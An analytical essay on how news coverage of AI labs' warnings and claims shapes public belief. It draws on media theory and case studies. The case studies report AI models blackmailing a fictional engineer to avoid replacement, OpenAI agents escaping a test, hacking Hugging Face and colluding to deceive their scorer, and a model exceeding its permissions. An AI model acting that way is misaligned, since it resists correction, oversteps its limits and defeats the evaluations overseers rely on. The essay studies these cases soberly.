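# How news coverage of AI developers' warnings and claims shapes public belief about AI risk

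## From a developer's statement to a reader's belief

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models (developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) regularly announce new capabilities. They and their staff also warn that AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, which researchers call existential risk. Most people learn of these statements from the news, in whatever form a newsroom presents them, and few read the originals.

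By autumn 2026, many Americans shared AI developers' worry about the technology without trusting the developers themselves. The Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. This is surprising because those leaders and their employees are among the most vocal sources of the warning. People may believe a warning from someone they distrust, as they might believe a confession, or they may have picked up the worry elsewhere. A poll cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires tracing how a developer's statement reaches the reader.

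### The chain

The path from a developer's statement to a reader's belief has six steps. A developer or an employee makes a statement, a newsroom chooses to cover it, and an editor frames it with a headline. A person sees the headline and may read on. The person's belief then changes or does not, and any change lasts or fades.

Most studies observe only one or two of these links. Researchers who code thousands of articles for tone don't learn who read them. When experimenters give volunteers a frightening story, they learn how it affects people who have to read it, but not whether those people would have clicked on it at home.

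The biggest stories do seem to reach many people. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times). But readers come to such news with prior ideas. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up the film *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

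### What the statements are worth as evidence

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. In summer 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Such a report proves that a kind of failure can happen, and outsiders, including the victim, can check parts of it. But it gives little idea of how often such failures occur, and the claim that AI could cause human extinction needs a separate argument.

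The safety report that a developer publishes alongside a new model gives the results of tests of whether the model will, for example, mislead the people who supervise it or help a user build a weapon. Because the testers run many trials, they can report how often a behaviour occurred, which can't be learned from a single incident. But the developer usually designs the tests and decides which to publish, and bad behaviour in a contrived scenario may be rare in ordinary use.

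Benchmark claims are even weaker evidence of danger. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, and a high score shows that a model is good at those tasks. The score is evidence of danger only if someone can show that this ability makes a particular harm easier.

The remaining kinds of statement are mostly judgement. An executive's essay is an argument from someone with inside knowledge and a large financial stake. An open letter shows how many informed people will sign a statement, though they may interpret it differently and seldom add new facts. Someone who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps a career, so a resignation is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But sincere people can be wrong, so it also matters whether the person saw something specific inside the company or drew a bleak conclusion from public facts.

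### How newsrooms select and frame

News values are the criteria by which journalists choose stories. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, listed twelve factors that make an event newsworthy, including negativity, unexpectedness, a clear meaning and the involvement of elite people or nations. They proposed that the more of these factors an event has, the more likely it is to become news (additivity), that strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another (complementarity), and that an event with few or none will not become news (exclusion). Coverage of the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus crises in four Norwegian newspapers mostly fitted the theory. Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What is news*, tried the list on three British dailies and found reason to add celebrity, good news and the newspaper's own agenda.

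On this account, a resignation from a famous lab has a great advantage over a safety report in getting news coverage, because it offers a named person, a conflict, a powerful company and a threat to everyone, all of which fit into one sentence. A long technical document has none of these until a reporter finds a striking scene in it. Galtung and Ruge also expected journalists to distort the events they select by emphasizing whatever made them newsworthy, and they expected selection and distortion to repeat at every step between the event and the reader.

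The theory is easier to illustrate than to test. *International News*, a later critique in the same journal, objected that most tests of additivity and complementarity had neglected data from outside the media, and that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. The first objection also applies to AI coverage, because a researcher trying to show that newsrooms prefer alarming statements needs a list of everything developers said, including statements that no newspaper reported.

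Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out, which can change how readers judge it. Several outlets framed the same Politico poll of September 2026 differently. The poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and "moderate" was the most common answer within that group. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), stayed close to the poll question. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented an estimate of risk as an emotion. Common Dreams, in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, also blamed industry "corruption" for the fear in its headline. Blaze Media (2026), in *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity*, left the finding out of the headline, so readers had to click to learn what "this" was.

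Agenda-setting is the separate effect of coverage on which issues people consider important, whatever they believe about them. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of registered voters from May and June 2026 in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Coverage could therefore lead more people to consider AI important without convincing more of them that extinction is likely, or the reverse.

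### Why bad news may weigh more

Negativity bias is the tendency to attend to bad information, and to weigh it, more than equally strong good information. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divided it into four elements:

- Negative potency: a bad event has more force than a good event of the same size. Losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases.
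- Steeper negative gradients: bad events grow worse, as they come nearer, faster than good events grow better. Dread of a dental operation climbs more sharply in the last days than pleasure at a coming party.
- Negativity dominance: a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. One cockroach spoils a good dinner, and no delicacy will rescue a plate of cockroaches.
- Negative differentiation: people describe bad things in finer detail. They have more words for unpleasant emotions than for pleasant ones.

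Dominance is easy to confuse with potency, but an example with money shows the difference. Suppose someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. Those figures already account for potency, so the two events together should cancel out. If the pair still feels like a loss, the remaining effect is dominance. Dominance is the element that matters most for an article that puts an alarming claim beside a reassuring one, because it predicts that even-handed reporting will leave readers more worried than their separate valuations of the two claims would warrant.

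The evidence for the four is uneven. Rozin and Royzman called the support for steeper gradients minimal and acknowledged a large literature on positive biases. They also reported an explanation from the psychologist Guido Peeters and his colleagues, who saw the bias as useful. In that account, bad events are rarer than good ones but more urgent, so it helps to expect good events while watching for bad ones. Testing whether the bias shows up in what people click on and share requires behavioural data.

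### How a signal grows or shrinks

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public alarm. They argued that information about a hazard passes through "amplification stations", such as the scientist who assesses it, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and friends. Each station strengthens some signals, weakens others, and adds or drops some before passing the message on. The volume of information, open dispute among experts, dramatisation, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud can all increase alarm. People and institutions then respond, and their responses (new rules, lost sales, distrust of related technologies) become new signals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, probably killed no one through radiation, yet it damaged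 the nuclear industry worldwide.

Amplification in this framework includes its opposite, called attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious hazards that the public took little interest in.

Their idea of signal value is particularly useful for AI. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because trains are familiar, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse may follow. They listed the resignation of officials "in conscience" as an event with high signal value, and took its message to be that managers are concealing the risks and cannot be trusted. If resignations from AI labs work in the same way, one story could both raise fear of AI and lower trust in its makers, which is the pattern in the Quinnipiac figures.

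The framework has some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew along the way. The framework is less useful as a standard for judging coverage. Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk to compare with a "distorted" one, although the puzzle they started from took the experts' assessment as its baseline. There is no agreed assessment of the risk of extinction from AI, so a researcher can find that a signal has grown stronger without knowing whether it now overstates the risk.

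### Three readings of the coverage

Some people think news coverage inflates fear of AI. President Trump takes the bluntest version of this position and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A milder version doesn't assume anyone is dishonest. It holds that editors pick the worst forecast because it makes the best story, readers remember it because it is the worst, and speculation turns into general dread.

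Others think that coverage passes on warnings the public has reason to heed. *AI's PR is in the toilet*, an opinion column from Blaze Media, argued that public unease is unsurprising when the people building a technology speak openly of catastrophe. In September 2026 the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. For people who take such estimates seriously, relaying them is like reporting a storm warning, and the failure to worry about is too little coverage, as with radon.

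The last reading is that coverage mainly makes the companies' products seem more powerful than they are. A model that might end the world must be very powerful, and therefore worth buying or investing in. This is hype, meaning claims about a technology's power, good or bad, that go beyond the evidence. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans took the leaders' warnings for marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed them. This reading could still be right if the leaders do believe their warnings, because a sincere warning can also promote a product.

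Each reading makes predictions that the others do not share.

| Where to look | Coverage inflates fear | Coverage passes on warranted warnings | Coverage inflates the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and headlines | Alarming statements beat reassuring ones with equal support; headlines go further than the statements | Coverage follows the strength of the evidence, so incidents count for more than essays | Capability claims run without outside checks; company voices dominate |
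| Attention over time | Worry rises with the number of stories and falls when they stop | Worry follows events and outlasts the coverage | Stories cluster around product launches |
| Effect on a reader | Fear rises whatever the standing of the source | Belief moves more for a well-placed source with hard evidence | Estimates of the models' power rise at least as much as fear |
| Knowledge | People who know more about AI worry less | People who know more worry as much or more | People who know more are less impressed |

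The readings can also be true together. A story may exaggerate what a model can do and still carry a sound warning about it.

### Why a belief that news has moved may still be right

Suppose an experiment shows that people who read about a resignation then give a higher probability of catastrophe than people who did not. That establishes a cause of the belief. Whether the belief is mistaken is another matter, since people also learn from the news that smoking causes cancer. What counts is how far the belief moved compared with how far the evidence should have moved it, and probability theory gives a rule for that:

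odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real starts with odds of 1 to 9. If a warning is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 2 to 9, and the reader should move to about 18%. Jumping to 50% would be an overreaction, and staying at 10% would ignore evidence. If developers would issue the same warning either way, for publicity, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning should not change anyone's estimate. Much of the disagreement between the three readings is about the size of this ratio.

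Newsrooms' choice of what to report also changes the ratio. Imagine a lab with 1,000 employees, each of whom has a 1 in 200 chance of resigning in public alarm in a given year if the danger is slight, and a 1 in 100 chance if it is grave. Either way, the chance of at least one such resignation is over 99%, so a reader learns almost nothing from a headline about one. The reader would learn much more from the yearly count, which would be about five if the danger is slight and about ten if it is grave, but the count makes a duller story. Repeated coverage can also mislead. Five outlets reporting the same resignation provide only one piece of evidence, but Kasperson and colleagues noted that people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources.

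The size of a majority also doesn't show whether its belief is accurate. Talking Points Memo, in *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, cautioned against treating majority opinion as a proxy for reality on extinction, and Blaze Media made the same point about the same poll. To call a belief inflated, a researcher needs a standard that is independent of both coverage and opinion. Such a standard exists for plain facts, such as what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, but not for a reader's estimate of the chance of extinction. A study can at most check whether that estimate responds to the things that ought to change it.

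## Case reports: five statements and the news they became

Reading a developer's statement alongside its news coverage is the simplest way to see what the coverage changed. The comparison shows which words a newsroom kept, dropped or added, but it doesn't measure what readers came to believe. The five statements below appeared between 2019 and 2026.

### GPT-2, February 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage of text. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said the lab was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". People might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or produce spam. OpenAI released a smaller version instead, which was 8% of the size according to MIT Technology Review.

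OpenAI called this decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time.

Little of the hedging reached the headlines. Robitzski (2019) ran under the headline *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release*. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* described the program in its opening sentence as "deemed too dangerous for public consumption". Some newsrooms were more careful. TechCentral.ie's headline, *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'*, quoted OpenAI's phrase, and the article mentioned the underwater fires.

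The headlines reported that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, and roughly why, but they dropped the company's uncertainty and presented the danger as known by calling the model "too dangerous to release". According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but hadn't been sure it was safe, and that their worry was about text generators in general.

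OpenAI had some part in this. Before the launch, it had emailed selected journalists under embargo. About half of the email covered the new model, and the rest covered the ethics of releasing such models. The Next Web said these were two different stories and that combining them had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not". Matt Gardner, a researcher, complained that journalists had received early access to the results when no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

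OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse". In covering that release on its news site, nine months after the explanation, the security company Sophos (2019) still described GPT-2 as a program whose creators had first thought it too dangerous to release.

The uneventful outcome undermines the headlines more than OpenAI's claim, which was only that misuse was possible. Outside OpenAI, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* also argued for caution, pointing out that fake news doesn't have to be consistent or convincing to spread, so a flawed text generator could still do harm.

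### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.

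The New York Times ran the headline *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, and the BBC ran *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. Both are close to the original statement, which was short enough to print in full. But the headlines are about what AI might do, whereas the statement is about priorities. It gave no probability, date or mechanism, and people can agree that a danger deserves attention while disagreeing widely about how likely it is.

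At least one person who signed felt that the news had misrepresented him. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that the coverage had surprised him. He didn't think AI would drive humanity extinct. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk worth taking seriously without panic. The coverage was fair in one respect, since "risk of extinction" was in the sentence he signed. But the headlines dropped the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison suggests, as "extinction" alone does not, that people can manage the problem, because governments already have agencies, treaties and budgets for pandemics and nuclear weapons.

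The two headlines also described the same list of names differently. "Industry leaders" leaves out the university researchers, while "experts" gives no sign of the companies' commercial interest. Readers need both facts to judge how seriously to take the warning.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test, May 2025

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a safety report of more than 100 pages, and a short passage in it became the news. Anthropic's testers had told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They then gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said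 the new system was more capable and shared the model's values.

Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. To provoke blackmail, the testers had built a scenario in which the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail more often than its earlier models did.

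TechCrunch's headline was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*. The BBC's was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Both headlines gave the behaviour and its trigger but left out that the scenario was fictional. No real engineer had tried to take the model offline, and the one in the emails was invented. The present tense also makes the behaviour sound like a habit. Both articles explained in the text that the company was fictional, so anyone who read past the headline could learn what had happened.

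The finding was real, and it held for more than one model. In June 2025, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al.) reported Anthropic's tests of 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Models from every developer resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts in at least some cases, though the researchers knew of no such case in real use. Together, the two reports support the modest but worrying claim that current models will sometimes choose serious harm when a scenario leaves them few other ways to reach a goal. The reports can't show how often that would happen in an ordinary office.

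The story lost more of its context with retelling. An opinion article in Fortune (March 2026) claimed that Anthropic's researchers had found AI systems "willing to kill to survive in testing". This seems to refer to another of the 2025 scenarios, a deliberately artificial one in which a model could let a fictional executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Only the words "in testing" hint at this set-up, and "willing" and "to survive" imply that the software has a will and a survival instinct.

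### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with the usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

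OpenAI titled its statement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*, which sounds more like a business deal than a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the main phrases, in which OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and the event as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". In the second phrase, OpenAI both admits a failure and praises its product.

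Axios chose a plain headline, but many newsrooms used the word "rogue", including BBC News in *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). The BBC headline attributes both "rogue" and "unprecedented" to OpenAI but puts only "unprecedented" in quotation marks. Cluley's *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (2026) includes another headline: "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation".

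In the Associated Press article *James Cameron tried to warn us*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) presented "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for the event, after the computer network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They also compared the event to the scene in *Jurassic Park* in which the velociraptors learn to open a door. Later in the article, they stated that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". The damage Hugging Face had disclosed by then amounted to "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets".

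Experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward rejected it because the agent had done what its makers asked, even though it cheated to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word in a limited sense. He saw no sign of malicious goals, but he thought hacking another company was clearly an unacceptable way to finish the task. The magazine's first story had used both "went rogue" and "ran amok".

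Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thought the word hid the real fault, which was OpenAI's carelessness. In his view, the company had connected an unpredictable program to powerful hacking tools and restricted it too loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replied that an AI following its instructions in a way nobody wanted is exactly what safety researchers had always warned about. Its example was the thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys the world to do so.

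The two sides mostly agree on what happened. They differ over whether "rogue" implies that the machine had a purpose of its own or only that it acted outside what its makers allowed. OpenAI's technical account in August described actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which supports the looser meaning. But headlines don't define the word, and a reader who has just seen "Skynet" will probably think the machine had its own purpose.

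The agents' apparent motive became clearer only in late August, when two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quoted their conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the automated system that marked the agents' work. Early accounts, including those of Scientific American and Astral Codex Ten, had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. But by the time of the attack the agents could already produce an answer to any task, as METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They still had to convince the scorer that they had obtained the answers legitimately. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages,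 and about 700 took part in the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was curiosity about how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

This finding fits neither version of the story. The agents were trying to pass a test, but they also tried to deceive the system that judged them by altering records of their own actions. A student who breaks in to learn how examiners catch cheats is more worrying than one who steals an answer sheet, because what the student learns could be used again. The correction makes the event less like *The Terminator* but arguably more serious for anyone who has to supervise such systems.

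It also arrived five weeks after the first headlines, and Fortune ran it under a headline about a "rogue AI attack". It isn't certain either, because the investigators inferred motives from what the agents wrote. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack, to search the records. They saw no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

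### GPT-6 Astra and its test scores, September 2026

The last case is a claim of success. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, a player has to work out the rules and aim of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games.

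ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and it controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed memory features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

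| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing how much the model reasoned. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

Both scores are valid, because the standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. OpenAI had already argued for its settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The argument is somewhat persuasive, since a person playing a game also remembers what they have just tried.

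Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do, though definitions vary. ARC Prize expected a future AGI to be able to solve the benchmark in the standard harness, where Astra was still more than a third short. The foundation called the results "a major milestone worth celebrating" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It also pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings.

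Even so, many headlines were about AGI, including *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) and *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quoted the head of the company that sells the chips that run these models.

The claim came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who ended his briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he was vaguer about Astra itself, saying "I think it might be about this model." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called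 AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term". Brockman's spoken remark thus gave OpenAI the headline without committing the company to the claim in writing.

The 99.9% figure also spread without the conditions under which it was measured. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examined a popular comparison of that figure with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold gain. The Next Web acknowledged making the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

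It was avoidable, because ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. Buntz (2026) put both in a headline that same day: *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Business Standard told readers that the 99.9% figure needs a caveat whenever anyone quotes it.

### The charge that warnings are publicity

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna give one of several versions of the idea that a warning can promote the product. They argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who warn it will end the world both assume that the technology is immensely powerful and almost inevitable. They say both groups also draw attention away from what companies are doing now, such as replacing workers with inferior software.

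Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, named a related habit "criti-hype" in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a promoter's exaggerated claims about what a technology will do but presents the result as a threat instead of a benefit. Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics and journalists, and criti-hype can occur without any scheming by companies. The opinion article in Fortune is a good example. Its author was alarmed by Anthropic's work and wasn't promoting it, but still credited the models with more than the tests had shown.

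Others suspect that the warnings are a deliberate attempt at regulatory capture, the economists' term for an industry bending the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A rich company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can, and a developer that gives its models away may be unable to comply at all. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open models. LeCun made similar accusations against the heads of the leading labs, but he had an interest too, since he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away at the time.

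The prospect of regulatory capture gives companies a reason to exaggerate the danger, but that doesn't tell us whether the danger is real. A drug company may support strict safety rules because they hurt smaller rivals, and untested drugs may still be dangerous. The extinction statement also fits this theory poorly, because it didn't propose any rules.

The suspicion that such warnings are self-promotion predates all of these writers' arguments about it. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many academics in the field saw no reason for withholding the model except to generate media hype. IEEE Spectrum also reported complaints of self-promotion. The announcement gave the critics some support, because alongside the warning OpenAI listed the tests on which GPT-2 had set new records and invited readers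 who found the work exciting to apply for a job.

One reply is that many of the people who warn have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in the same month as the 2023 statement, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio was a university professor, and the signatories also included Bill McKibben, who is best known for writing about climate change. The accusation of capture fails for people like these. Bender and Hanna's argument still applies, because it is about what the warning assumes rather than why someone gives it, and a climate writer can sincerely overestimate what a machine can do. Researchers also gain some prestige when people think their field might decide the world's fate.

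Outside investigators are a stronger answer because they can check facts. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face later published a technical account with evidence from its own systems. People can therefore believe the attack happened without trusting OpenAI. METR and Redwood then corrected the common story about motive, which people running an advertising exercise would have had little reason to do.

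The two investigating organisations weren't wholly independent. OpenAI invited them, supplied the records and provided about $400,000 worth of access to its models, though they took no payment for the report. Both organisations also exist because their staff think AI may be dangerous. At least one investigator expressed more alarm than OpenAI did in its statements. Ajeya Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot and possibly the last, and said these were her personal views. Her account of the attack rests on evidence, but her estimate of how close it came to a takeover is a judgement that outsiders can't check in the same way.

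The remaining reply is that companies have delayed or dropped work out of caution. Fried reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, and Mother Jones reported that it had slowed some research after the break-in. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it had permission to do in internal tests.

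A company that saw no danger would publish an essay more readily than it would give up sales, so a pause is better evidence than an essay that a company sees danger. This applies to the September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace.

It is hard to say how much better delays are as evidence of what a company believes. By August OpenAI had accidentally hacked another company, and a firm in that position might pause because of lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, even if its managers thought extinction absurd. Outsiders also don't know what the delays cost, and withholding a model can bring attention that is hard to buy, as happened with GPT-2.

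Some admissions are also hard to explain as publicity. Calling a model too powerful flatters the product, and Newport noted that the excitement over Anthropic's model Mythos had earned the company a good deal of credibility in cybersecurity. But saying that a model doesn't stay within its limits is a poor sales pitch to a business that wants to give it real work. So is OpenAI's admission, which Forlini reported, that it had taken about a week to discover what its agents had done. These statements are good evidence that OpenAI regards loss of control as a practical problem, but weaker evidence about whether AI could end humanity.

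### Which reading fits which case

The view that coverage mainly inflates the products fits Astra best. The boldest claim came from an executive, and many newsrooms led with it even though an outside check was available the same day. Warnings played no part, so this case supports the charge of hype but not the charge that warnings are a form of hype.

The Hugging Face break-in best supports the view that the news passes on warnings people have reason to heed. The victim confirmed the break-in, and independent investigators found it at least as troubling as the early reports had, though the film references added fear that the facts did not support. The extinction statement supports this view less well. Newspapers relayed it fairly accurately, but it was an opinion, and its worth depends on how much a reader trusts the people who signed it.

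GPT-2 and the blackmail test both support the view that coverage inflates fear, since in each case the headlines left out the qualification that made the statement reasonable. Calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" also made it sound more impressive than it would have if the headlines had mentioned its mistakes, such as writing about underwater fires.

That overlap makes it hard to decide between the readings by comparing texts. When an editor drops "in a fictional scenario", the model seems more menacing, but also cleverer and more independent. The same cut encourages both fear and hype, so the wording alone doesn't show whether readers became more afraid of the technology or more inclined to buy it.

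### Limits of the comparison

These five cases were chosen because they are famous, and dramatic headlines may have made some of them famous, so they probably exaggerate how often the news distorts what developers say. Most safety reports and benchmark scores get a routine article or none, and a list of well-known stories leaves out any warning that every newsroom ignored. The headlines are also a selection, as Axios and TechCentral.ie wrote sober ones about the same events. Five cases can't establish whether dramatic or sober headlines were typical. Establishing that would require counting each kind in a large sample of articles collected by a fixed rule.

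None of the cases shows an effect on belief. The Next Web wrote of GPT-2 that the public "likely still believes" OpenAI had made a text generator too dangerous to release. That may well be true, but it was a guess, not based on a survey of readers. People who saw the headline may have read to the end of the article, dismissed it, or soon forgotten it.

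## Content analyses: the tone, topics and sources of AI news

In a content analysis, researchers sort a large sample of articles into categories such as "positive" and "negative" and count the articles in each. The totals can show whether dramatic headlines like those about GPT-2 and the blackmail test are typical.

### How articles become numbers

A keyword search also collects irrelevant articles. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language newspapers for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including false matches such as "Air India". They kept the 8,924 that had AI among their three main topics. This filter would exclude an election article that mentions AI once, although readers may remember the mention.

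In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs from The New York Times. Three workers rated how pessimistic or optimistic each paragraph was about the future of AI, and they agreed on which it was 70% of the time.

That is less agreement than it sounds, because coders sometimes agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

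kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Two coders who each label 70% of paragraphs optimistic at random will agree on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If chance agreement was that high here, 70% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This rough estimate suggests that single ratings were unreliable. Totals over thousands of paragraphs are more reliable because random errors mostly cancel out, although errors shared by all the coders do not.

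Coders can also be too generous or too strict. Fast and Horvitz checked this for paragraphs about military uses of AI. They chose to count a paragraph if even one worker voted for it, though about a fifth of the paragraphs counted this way weren't about military uses. Requiring two votes eliminated these errors but missed 41% of the relevant paragraphs.

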